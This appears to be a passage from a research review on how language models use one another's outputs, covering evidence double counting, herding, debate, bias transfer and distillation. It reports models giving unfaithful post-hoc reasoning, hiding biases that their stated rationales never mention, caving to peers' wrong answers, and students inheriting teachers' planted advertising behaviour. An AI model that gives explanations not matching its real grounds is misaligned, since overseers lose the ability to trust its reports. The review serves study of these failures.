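Telling readers to count each source only once is the right remedy for exact copies, but several reports from one source can contain more information than a single report. For example, two doctors who read the same X-ray are both affected by any flaw in the image, but one may notice something the other missed.

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) measured this effect in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*. Two sources each issued three reports on a yes-or-no question, and each report was right 65 percent of the time. Three agreeing reports from one source are worth three independent reports if their errors are unrelated, but only one if they are copies. They are worth 1.7 independent reports if their errors have a correlation of 0.3, and 1.3 if the correlation is 0.6.

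When the prompt stated all these facts, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right probability in nearly all of 2,976 cases. Claude Haiku 5.5 overcounted, treating three copies as 2.9 independent reports. An instruction to use only each source's earliest report cut Haiku's typical error from 18 to 3 percentage points when the reports were copies. When the reports' errors were unrelated, the same instruction raised Haiku's error from 12 to 21 points and raised Opus's and Sol's from almost nothing to 21. A note warning against both overcounting and undercounting did no noticeable harm, but it helped Haiku much less than the instruction did when the reports were copies.

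Readers can also overreact to a source tag by treating a single source as evidence against a claim, when it is only weak evidence for it. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64 percent of claims from a single report with no note, but rejected every claim when given three identical reports and a note that they shared one source. It also rejected true claims about invented people.

### Where source tags can come from

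These remedies depend on someone knowing which reports share a source. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) found that wrongly splitting one source's content into several groups shifted models' decisions by 10 to 33 percentage points. Wrongly merging separate sources shifted decisions about as far in the opposite direction.

Software can work out some tags from the text. Metales and colleagues found that a standard test for similar wording linked 92 percent of lightly edited news reprints to the original, but none of the versions rewritten by language models. They then tried a test that classifies a report as a copy if it contains few new names, numbers or quotations. This caught 91 percent of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged only one of 100 pairs of independent reports. When phi4 was given only one report from each group of detected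 copies, it accepted 14 percent of the rewritten lies instead of more than half, and its acceptance rate for true claims fell by only 2.4 percentage points.

The test did worse when the rewriter had added invented details, and phi4 then still accepted 34 percent of the lies. It also caught only 17 percent of the real articles that journalists had based on a common source, because journalists usually add details of their own. People who copy a decision and then find their own reasons for it similarly add to what they copied, so such a test would probably miss many of them.

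Bara's experiments show how badly software can go wrong when it relies on the text. A language model read the same document up to 32 times and reported an estimate each time. A program that treated the reports as independent gave a range that contained the true value 94 percent of the time with one report, but only 26 percent with 32. Another program grouped reports by similarity. The number of groups changed by 1.4 on average when the documents presented their evidence differently, but by only 0.04 when the number of separate sources quadrupled.

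Training can make models less sensitive to repetition even without tags. Schuster and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice. Combined with an instruction to consider the sources' credibility, this training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79 percent. Telling models to disregard repetition had not been enough for most of them. The training used exact copies, so it may not help with paraphrases.

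The best tags are records made when the information is passed on, because people often can't supply them afterwards. Someone who doesn't realize that Ann's choice influenced them will leave her out when listing their sources, just as the shoppers left out the position of the stockings. With language models, the operator can log which documents and answers each model received before it wrote its explanation. Readers can then see that two models received the same report, even if neither explanation mentions it.

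## What language models do with each other's reasoning

Researchers can tell from a log that one model read another's answer, but not what difference the answer made. To find out, they can adapt the hint test by replacing the hint with the other model's answer. They can also delete the reasons from a message and leave only the conclusion, or make a model answer before it has written any reasoning.

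### Seeing only what other models chose

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* tested action-only observation with 168,480 agents, each a copy of one of 13 models with its own persona. Each agent saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Some agents also saw how many recommendations each song already had, but the agents exchanged no messages.

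For each model, the researchers ran one group without counts, eight groups with counts next to randomly ordered titles, and eight with the titles ranked by count. They measured the effect of the counts by

D = sum over all songs of p × log(p / q),

where p is a song's share of the recommendations when agents saw the counts and q is its share when they did not. D is zero if the counts make no difference. With titles in random order, it was about nine times as high on average as in Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people downloaded unfamiliar songs. With ranked titles, it was about four times as high.

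Early choices had lasting effects. With ranked titles, the first 30 agents' recommendations predicted a song's later popularity better than did its appeal to agents who saw no counts. This held for all 13 models. In Music Lab, early mistakes tended to fade, with popularity moving closer to independent appeal in the second half of the experiment in 15 of 16 groups, but the models showed no consistent correction.

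Models that scored higher on a general benchmark herded less, and GPT-5 herded about as much as people did when the titles were ranked. The comparison with people is rough, because people listened to the songs and chose how many to try. Choosing between songs also has no right answer, so following the crowd was not necessarily a mistake.

*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) tested four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 2,500 multiple-choice questions. The models answered, saw the answers of six invented peers, without reasons, and answered again. When the peers were split, with three choosing the right answer and the other three each choosing a different wrong one, the models changed 15.6 percent of their right answers to wrong ones. This rose to 62.9 percent when all six peers gave the same wrong answer. The models corrected 32.7 percent of their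 wrong answers when the peers were split and 51.5 percent when all six were right.

Qu and colleagues conclude that models are easier to mislead than to correct. They suggest this is partly because the questions a model gets wrong are harder, and partly because a bare answer doesn't show the model where it went wrong. The baseline also exaggerates the difference, because its peers were split but already favored the right answer. Making all six peers right adds three votes for that answer, while making them all wrong removes three and gives all six to a single wrong answer.

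The four models also behaved very differently from one another. When its peers were unanimous, Qwen2.5-7B gave up 95.5 percent of its right answers and corrected 98.2 percent of its wrong ones, so it almost always followed the group, whether or not the group was right. Gemma-2-9B gave up 18.4 percent of its right answers and corrected 5.0 percent of its wrong ones.

A model that adopts its peers' answer can conceal information, as Carol did when she copied Ann and Bob. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), models that switched to the majority's answer still carried internal traces of the fact behind their original answer. Another model could not detect those traces from the final answers alone.

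### Answers that change before the reasoning starts

In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) let models read one another's reasoning as well. They used 2,400 questions about knowledge, moral judgment and safety. Three copies of a model answered each question separately, then read one another's responses and answered again, for three rounds. In a control condition called reflection, each copy reconsidered its answer just as often without seeing the others' responses.

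The researchers then looked at responses in which a model had changed its answer. They deleted the reasoning it had written before the new answer and made it answer immediately. The table shows how often it still gave the new answer.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| After reading the other copies' responses | 65.4 percent | 52.4 percent | 48.5 percent |
| After reconsidering alone | 22.3 percent | 35.4 percent | 12.6 percent |

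About half to two thirds of the changes that followed a debate did not depend on the reasoning the model then wrote. That reasoning looks like post-hoc rationalization, and a third model that read it could mistake it for an independent argument.

The written reasoning may still have had some effect, because these early preferences were easy to disturb. The gap between debate and reflection stayed about the same when the researchers inserted neutral filler before making Qwen answer, but it fell from 43 points to under 5 when they inserted Qwen's reasoning about an unrelated question.

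### What makes a message persuasive

To separate the effects of answers and reasons, Batra and colleagues showed models either their peers' final answers alone or the reasoning with the final answer line removed. They measured how each changed the ratio of the probability of the peer's answer to that of the model's own. For Qwen, the bare answer multiplied this ratio by about 1.8 and the reasoning by about 3.7. On the logarithmic scale the researchers used, the reasoning accounts for 69 percent of the two effects combined for Qwen and 60 percent for Gemma.

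The models may still not have judged the arguments on their merits, because reasoning usually makes its conclusion obvious even without the last line and is much longer than an answer. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of length by having one model try to change another's answer. The persuader sent an argument either alone or with additional text, such as padding, random tokens or a repeated conclusion. These additions were as long as the persuader's own chain of thought.

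| Text added to the argument | Readers persuaded |
|---|---|
| None | 46.3 percent |
| The persuader's chain of thought | 65.8 percent |
| Meaningless padding | 62.3 percent |
| Random tokens | 61.6 percent |
| The conclusion, repeated | 70.9 percent |
| Another model's chain of thought on the same question | 32.4 percent |

Most of the chain of thought's persuasive effect therefore required no reasoning. The last row shows that readers paid some attention to the content, since an argument was less convincing when it came with a chain of thought that didn't belong to it. Models that reasoned before answering were also harder to persuade to abandon correct answers. Turning this reasoning on lowered the persuasion rate by 3.4 points on average when the persuader sent only its argument, and by 10.4 points when it also sent its chain of thought.

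Information about the source also affects how persuasive a peer's response is. Batra and colleagues described some peers as professors and others as ordinary members of the public, with either a strong or a poor record on similar questions. All three models gave more weight to the record than to the title, and a professor with a poor record was less persuasive than a peer with no description. That weighting is sensible, but the models' preference for text labeled as their own is harder to justify. Measured by the same ratio, a model was two to four times as likely to choose a peer's answer when the peer's response was presented as the model's own earlier one.

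### Effective independent voters

Debate made the groups only slightly more accurate. For Qwen and Gemma, the majority answer after three rounds was right 1.2 percentage points more often than a simple vote on the first answers. For Llama the gain was 0.5 points and could be due to chance. But all three copies agreed on a wrong answer more often after debate than after reflection, by 3.1 points for Qwen, 3.6 for Gemma and 7.4 for Llama.

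Voting corrects errors only if the voters make different ones. If three independent voters are each right 70 percent of the time, their majority is right 78 percent of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, it is right only 70 percent of the time. The number of effective independent voters is the number of independent judges that would correct errors as well as a given group whose errors are correlated. For three voters it is

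3 / (1 + 2r),

where r is the correlation between any two voters' correctness. The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each voter's correctness has variance v, the average of three voters has variance v(1 + 2r)/3, while the average of n independent voters has variance v/n. Setting the two equal gives n = 3/(1 + 2r). Three voters count as three if r is 0, as 1.5 if r is 0.5, and as one if r is 1.

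Batra and colleagues also ran debates of twelve rounds. On questions where the copies had first disagreed, three copies were worth only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters after debate (correlations of 0.90 to 0.97), compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after reflection (correlations of 0.21 to 0.38). After twelve rounds, 94 to 99 percent of the debating groups were unanimous. In the three-round debates, groups that began with a two-to-one split and became unanimous adopted the original majority's answer 73 to 83 percent of the time.

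A figure close to one is not in itself a fault, because three models that shared all their evidence perfectly would also agree, and would be right or wrong together. But these debates added little accuracy, and anyone who treats the final agreement as three separate opinions makes the error of persuasion bias. Whoever runs the models can avoid this by counting their first answers instead.

### Reasons compared with bare answers

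*Who Convinced Whom?* measures how much reasons sway a model, but not whether they make it more accurate than bare answers would. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 difficult multiple-choice questions. On 1,040 questions where they disagreed, each copy answered again under three conditions: without seeing the others' responses, after seeing only the others' answers, and after seeing both their answers and their reasoning.

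| | Individual accuracy on disputed questions | Majority accuracy on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| First answers | 36.88 percent | 76.22 percent |
| Reconsidered alone | 42.17 percent | 77.35 percent |
| Saw the others' answers | 44.48 percent | 77.18 percent |
| Saw answers and reasoning | 45.87 percent | 77.35 percent |

Individual copies of the model were 1.4 points more accurate when they exchanged reasons than when they exchanged only answers. But the majority answer was no more accurate than when each copy reasoned again on its own, even though exchanging reasons used 57 percent more text.

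The gain was so small because seeing reasons made the copies more willing to follow their peers, whether the peers were right or wrong, and did not make them better at telling the difference. Among copies that began with the right answer, 24.4 percent switched to a peer's wrong one when they saw bare answers, and 32.1 percent did when they saw reasoning. Among copies that began with a wrong answer and had at least one peer with the right one, the share that switched to the right answer rose from 33.1 to 40.4 percent. Hao and colleagues adjusted these figures for how many peers supported each copy's first answer.

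Another experiment tested how well models resist bad reasons. One peer gave a wrong answer, worded in four ways. The researchers chose 500 cases in which GPT-4o was likely to be misled, so the table shows the effect of the wording, not how often models are misled in general.

| What the peer sent | GPT-4o misled | DeepSeek-V4-Flash misled | Qwen3-Plus misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong answer | 64.4 percent | 20.0 percent | 23.4 percent |
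| The answer and a claim that it is correct | 64.8 percent | 23.8 percent | 37.8 percent |
| The answer and general text that solves nothing | 78.2 percent | 11.8 percent | 36.4 percent |
| The answer and a plausible wrong argument | 87.0 percent | 37.2 percent | 54.4 percent |

A wrong answer misled all three models more often when it came with a plausible argument than when it came alone. DeepSeek was less likely to accept an answer accompanied by empty text than an answer alone. A good reader would do the same, because a peer who knew the answer would probably have said something more useful.

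*Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) also compared reasons with bare answers, using two 3-billion-parameter models. Each model heard from one peer that was always right and one that was always wrong. Adding the peers' reasoning improved accuracy in three of four tests and reduced it in the fourth, from 67.6 to 56.7 percent. After the models were trained to answer correctly in this setting, their accuracy was 84 to 87 percent with reasoning and 43 to 76 percent with bare answers.

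These tests appear to have used only a few dozen problems each, but the large differences after training suggest that even small models can learn to use a peer's reasons to judge whether the peer is right. GPT-4o had no such training, and its peers were copies of itself, so they could give it little new information.

Training also made the small models dependent on their peers. When both peers were wrong, accuracy fell to 20–49 percent with reasoning and 5–14 percent without it, so the reasoning gave only partial protection.

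### Harmful and useful changes

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, ran debates among ten combinations of GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. On common-sense questions, debate lowered the accuracy of the majority answer in all ten groups, by up to 8 percentage points. On school mathematics problems, it raised accuracy in six. This difference fits the experiments on people, in which arguments helped most when listeners could check them. Telling the models they would score a point for each right answer did not make them keep their right answers more often.

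Wynn and colleagues found that models changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. Hao and colleagues found that useful changes were at least as common as harmful ones in all eight combinations of model and test they tried. These results conflict less than they appear to, because 63 percent of the first answers to the disputed questions in Hao's main test were wrong, which left more answers to correct than to spoil. The opposite is true for a group that starts with mostly right answers. A fair comparison of models therefore requires measuring the share of right answers they give up and the share of wrong answers they correct, as Qu and colleagues did.

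### Wrong messages and good evidence

In most of these experiments, the models had only the question and one another's responses. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave the receiving model its own evidence. One model answered a question and sent its answer and reasoning to a second, which also had relevant documents or a description of a database. The second model answered both with and without the message. The main tests covered five sets of tasks and five receiving models.

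Messages often helped when the reader would otherwise have been wrong. But in 2,667 cases where the reader could answer correctly on its own, the message led it to a wrong answer 297 times (11.1 percent). The rate was 32 percent for the worst combination of model and task. The researchers examined 82 such cases and found that the reader had copied the sender's specific wrong answer in 77 of them (94 percent), so the messages were not just distracting the readers.

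Gong and colleagues use free disposal, the ability to ignore a message, as their benchmark and take losses as a sign that models lack it. The losses on wrong messages do not prove this, because Blackwell's guarantee that information cannot hurt an ideal reader holds only on average. Averaged over all messages, readers with their own evidence lost only 0.6 points, which could easily be due to chance.

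Other results from the study are better evidence against free disposal. Telling readers to prioritize their own evidence did not reduce the errors, and neither did letting them answer before seeing the message. In 60 sampled chains of thought from cases where a message had overridden a right answer, readers almost always cited the relevant evidence but still gave the sender's wrong answer.

Readers also followed conclusions that the reasoning no longer supported. Changing only the last line of a message and one sentence that stated the conclusion had a statistically significant effect on readers' accuracy in four of nine tests.

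Yet a message with a wrong conclusion can still be informative. In one test, the model Kimi K2.6 sent wrong answers to 87 questions, but its messages raised readers' scores on those questions by 10.5 points on average. Scores fell by 22.8 points on the 18 questions that readers could answer alone and rose by 19.1 on the other 69. In 86 percent of the 22 questions where a wrong message helped, the right answer appeared somewhere in Kimi's reasoning, so a reader who saw only its final answer would have missed it. These results directly support the second view, that a flawed explanation can be good evidence.

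Filtering out wrong messages is hard because removing a correct one lowers readers' accuracy by 21 to 25 points. On a database task where 61 percent of the messages were wrong, a filter would improve accuracy only if at least 66 percent of the messages it blocked were wrong. On a task where 13 percent were wrong, about 94 percent of the blocked messages would have to be wrong.

### Replying to a particular argument

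*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared 3,211 debates that ended in a wrong answer with 500 that ended in a right one. Reasoning errors occurred in 35 percent of both. The groups agreed too early in 71 percent of the failed debates and 20 percent of the successful ones. Part of this difference is to be expected, since agreeing early does no harm when the answer is right. Still, the result suggests that successful groups made similar mistakes at first and then corrected them. Letting models search for evidence reduced failures on two sets of questions from 74.6 to 36.4 percent. Increasing the number of models from three to seven had no significant effect.

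In an ordinary debate, each model reads all the responses, but none has to point out a particular mistake. *Beyond Answer Sharing* (Bao, Du and colleagues, 2026) added a step in which four copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B each wrote separate advice to every other copy about that copy's reasoning. Across three tests, individual accuracy averaged 3.6 points higher than in ordinary debate. On problems from a mathematics competition, it rose from 29.8 to 35.4 percent. Changing only the general instructions for the debate raised accuracy by less than a point.

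The gain probably comes from advice that addresses the specific mistake made by the model reading it, as when people in a discussion answer one another's objections. The drawback is that four models have to write twelve pieces of advice before each revision.

### Newer models

Many of the models in these experiments are small or old, so the results may be too pessimistic about the strongest ones. In the song experiment, more capable models herded less. In the study of upstream messages, which included newer models such as Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.4, more accurate senders misled readers less often, but readers still copied their mistakes.

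Neither these tests of newer models nor the earlier ones on forecasting and repeated reports compared reasons with bare answers. The direct evidence on whether reasons make a later model more accurate comes from GPT-4o and the two small models. Reasons added 1.4 points for individual copies of GPT-4o and nothing for the group beyond the gain from thinking again. They added much more for the two small models after training.

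## Whether unstated biases pass from one language model to another

A language model can learn something useful from another model's reasons and still pick up an unstated bias. Suppose a bank uses two models to assess loans. The first reads the full application, including whether the applicant belongs to group X or group Y, and writes a rationale that cites only income and job history. The second reads the rationale and decides whether to approve the loan without seeing the applicant's group.

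Two applicants, one from group X and one from group Y, both earn $60,000 and have changed jobs twice in three years. The first model writes that the X applicant's solid income outweighs the job changes, but that the Y applicant's job changes cast doubt on the income. The bias is in how much weight each fact gets, so both rationales have the facts right and either would look reasonable alone.

Suppose the groups are equally large and repay equally often. In group X, 80 percent of the applicants who would repay get a favorable rationale, and so do 40 percent of those who would not. In group Y, the figures are 70 and 30 percent. A favorable rationale therefore multiplies the odds of repayment by 2 for an applicant from X and by 2.3 for one from Y. The second model isn't given the applicant's group, so the best it can do is use the average, 2.1, for everyone. If it approves everyone with a favorable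 rationale, the approval rate will be 10 percentage points lower for Y than for X, the same gap that the first model's decisions would have produced.

The same bias would pass to the second model if it saw only the first model's decision and followed it. A rationale makes this more likely if it makes the second model more willing to follow the decision, but it can also help if it contains enough facts for the second model to make its own judgment.

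### Finding biases that models do not mention

An unverbalized bias is a factor that changes a model's decisions but does not appear in its stated reasons. Hint tests can't find such biases unless someone thinks to plant the right cue. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search:

1. A language model reads 30 sample applications and proposes factors that might affect the decision, such as religion or writing style.
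2. Another model writes two versions of each application that differ in one factor. A third discards factors whose versions also differ in other ways.
3. The model under test decides on both versions. A statistical test checks whether the changed decisions go mostly in one direction.
4. Another model reads the reasoning behind the changed decisions. If more than 30 percent of these cases cite the factor, the program drops it.

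Researchers tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions and found 52 unverbalized biases, which changed acceptance rates by 3.4 percentage points on average. The table shows five of them. The last column gives the share of changed decisions in which the reasoning cited the factor.

| Task and model | Factor the model favored | Effect on acceptance | Cited in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
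| Loans, Claude Sonnet 4 | Minority ethnicity | 6.0 points | 1.7 percent |
| Loans, Claude Sonnet 4 | Minority religion | 3.7 points | 12.4 percent |
| Loans, Gemma 3 27B | Formal writing | 4.4 points | 2.4 percent |
| Admissions, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Female applicant | 4.3 points | 10.9 percent |
| Hiring, QwQ-32B | Knowledge of Spanish | 4.0 points | 11.8 percent |

In one pair of loan applications that closely resembles the bank example, Claude Sonnet 4 assessed a janitor who reported an income of $156,564. When the application described the janitor as Caucasian, the model treated the income as a sign of possible fraud and rejected the loan. When the application described the janitor as African American, the model described the same income as strong and approved the loan.

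Every gender bias in the study favored women, and every racial or ethnic bias favored minorities. Other tasks give different results. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five models estimate salaries from résumés with identical qualifications. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates, by 1 to 3 percent on average. The researchers had added descriptions such as "decisive" or "empathetic", which accounted for part of the gap. When only the name, title and pronouns differed, some models still gave men higher estimates, but the rationales rarely differed significantly in how warm or assertive they made the candidate sound.

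The automated search can find only the factors that a model proposes. It detected 85 percent of the secret biases that Arcuschin and colleagues planted in a model. An unmentioned factor that it finds may be legitimate. A model may also be unfair even if the search finds no unverbalized biases. Grok 4.1 Fast had none in admissions largely because it mentioned applicants' backgrounds so often, and the search counts even a remark that a factor is irrelevant as a mention.

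### Biased reasoning and biased answers

A bank that screens the first model's reasoning for prejudice may still miss such biases. In *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how closely biased reasoning and biased answers were linked in five small models. The models answered questions designed to elicit stereotypes, and a larger model judged whether their reasoning was biased. The correlation between biased reasoning and biased answers was below 0.6 for every model and every kind of bias. Even a correlation of 0.6 would leave almost two thirds of the variation in the answers unexplained. The true link may be stronger, though, because the researchers counted every wrong answer as biased, including ordinary mistakes.

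Screening a model's reasoning for bias would catch some cases. *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?* (2026) found that biased reasoning led to biased code 56.1 percent of the time in a medical task. But in one of its examples, a model wrote that it should be cautious about bias and then produced biased code. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (Pearman, Osborne et al., 2026) also found logically correct reasoning that ended in a biased answer.

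### When a model reads another's reasoning

Researchers can test whether reading alone passes on a bias by removing the original cue and keeping only the text. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Thought Branches*, using a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 40 multiple-choice questions on which a hint made a wrong answer more common. For each question, they picked a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the question, gave the model the opening sentences of that chain and let it continue. The more sentences the model received, the more often it chose the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, so a reader could not have avoided the bias by rejecting a single sentence.

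This shows that a hint's influence can survive in text that never mentions it. It doesn't show that such text is more persuasive than other mistaken reasoning, because the researchers chose only chains that ended in the hinted answer. The model also continued the text as if it were its own, and Batra and colleagues found that models give extra weight to text presented that way.

Macar and colleagues also had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview job candidates whose résumés differed only in the name. On average, the kinds of sentences in the model's reasoning, such as those describing a candidate as overqualified, accounted for 77.5 percent of the difference in its decisions about Black women and White men. This suggests that most of the bias was in text that a second model could read, but the researchers did not have one read it.

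Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, tested a case closer to the bank example. They had four models write nearly a million résumé summaries, showing them the candidates' names but requiring them to leave the names out. The sentences about work experience stayed largely the same whatever the name, but the sentence about how well the candidate suited the job varied more, usually slightly but occasionally a lot. When a language model then made simulated hiring decisions, these differences made its decisions less stable but did not consistently harm any group. A candidate could therefore lose an interview because of a name that the model making the decision never saw, and a comparison of group averages would not reveal it.

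Other summaries do change in a consistent direction. According to *Sex and gender in digital mental health*, Rickman had models summarize 617 care records, once with the patient as a man and once as a woman. Google's Gemma described men's cognitive decline and fracture risk objectively, but recast the same facts about women as emotional sensitivity and anxiety. Meta's Llama 3 did not show this difference.

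In *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) secretly instructed one model to favor female students when it described patterns in school records. Another model read the description and predicted which students would fail mathematics. With Gemini 3 in both roles, the gap between the predicted failure rates of male and female students shifted by 23 percentage points in women's favor. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 or DeepSeek-V3.2, the gap hardly changed. The predicting model apparently still had access to each student's gender, so it could apply a preference that it could not have applied in the bank example.

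None of these experiments reproduces the bank example in full. Researchers have shown directly that text written under a hidden influence can sway the same model after that influence is gone, and that decisions based on summaries without names can still depend on the name. They have not shown directly that a rationale can pass a consistent group bias to a different model that cannot see the group, but this is a plausible inference because models often copy one another's wrong answers. The studies also don't compare the effect of a rationale with that of the bare decision, so they can't show whether the reasons made the bias worse.

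### When a model trains on another's answers

Developers often use distillation, which means training one model (the student) on text written by another (the teacher). If the bank trained a new model on old applications and the first model's decisions, the new model could learn from the pattern in those examples to treat the groups differently, even though no rationale mentioned the groups.

Distillation can also strengthen a bias. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025), researchers made a teacher model advertise an organization called Gibble. On tasks new to both models, the student inserted the advertisements six times as often as the teacher. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) reports stereotypes in 10.5 percent of distilled models' responses to harmless prompts, compared with 4.9 percent for ordinary models. This comparison alone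 doesn't show that the stereotypes came from the teacher.

A student model can even acquire a trait from text that seems unrelated to it, an effect called subliminal learning. In the original experiment, as described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A student trained only on the numbers sometimes named the cat as its favorite animal. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added parameters, so it may not occur with every kind of training.

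The effect extends beyond odd preferences. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that had learned to count letters wrote answers to general instructions, and training on these answers made a student better at counting letters. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) trained students on filtered records of a biased teacher's actions. The students still picked up the bias, even though the remaining actions looked more cautious than an ordinary model's.

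An unstated bias may pass from a teacher model to a student model because training on the teacher's text moves the student's parameters toward the teacher's. If both started from the same base model, the student may then share behavior that the text never expressed. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) supports this explanation with evidence that the internal patterns corresponding to a trait carried over between two versions of the same model but not between model families.

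Cloud and colleagues found that number sequences passed on traits mainly when teacher and student shared a base model. Later work has found some transfer without a shared base model. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) used a million number sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats to train another Qwen model and a Llama model. After training, the second Qwen model named the cat in 57 to 80 percent of its answers, and the Llama model did so in a few percent, up from none. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) also found transfer between small models of different sizes, which cannot have started with the same parameters.

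Rationales are written in ordinary language, which may carry traits more easily than numbers do. The study of Qwen and Llama cites work by Draganov and colleagues in which natural-language text passed traits between model families. But a taste for cats is very different from a bias in lending, and these experiments do not test whether a student model picks up a group bias that its teacher never states. Subliminal learning also requires training, so it does not explain what happens when a model only reads a rationale.

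### Comparing the remedies

The bank could give the second model the application itself, with the applicant's group removed, and have it weigh income and job history and decide before it reads the rationale. This removes the first model's influence, but the second model may have biases of its own, and names or addresses may still reveal the group.

Telling a model to ignore a person's group is less reliable. In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026), a person reported the color of a chip drawn from one of two urns, and a model had to decide how much to trust the report. Models told to ignore the person's race or gender often disregarded their evidence as well.

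Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, asked two models what they would have decided if they had not known a person's race and gender. They compared these imagined blind answers with the models' actual blind answers, given when the information was withheld. On a log-odds scale, GPT-4.1's ordinary answers differed from its actual blind answers by 3.9 on average, and its imagined blind answers differed from them by 9.2. When the researchers showed each model the answer of a copy of itself that had not seen the information, the models mostly adopted that answer, and no significant bias for or against any group remained.

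The bank could also run the first model on several versions of each application and pass on all the answers. If the decision changed with the applicant's group, the second model would have a reason to discount it. But one changed decision is weak evidence of bias. In the tests by Arcuschin and colleagues, 5 to 20 percent of pairs led to different decisions. If 10 percent of pairs differ and the net effect is 3.4 points, 6.7 percent differ in the direction of the bias and 3.3 percent in the opposite direction. The bank would therefore have to repeat the question several times for each version, and would still have to guess which factors to vary.

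A second model from another company should be less prone to subliminal learning, but it still can't discount an unstated cause. It may also have the same biases. The seven models in *Biases in the Blind Spot* came from five companies, and their gender and racial biases were all in the same direction.

A reader that is not a language model differs more from the predicting model than another language model does. Wu and colleagues added a conventional statistical predictor and let another language model decide only when the statistical predictor and the predicting model disagreed. When they planted a bias in favor of women in the predicting model alone, this setup reduced the bias's effect by 74 percent on average. The setup worked much less well for Gemini 3 when every language model in the system had the same planted bias, because the model that settled the disagreements was biased too.
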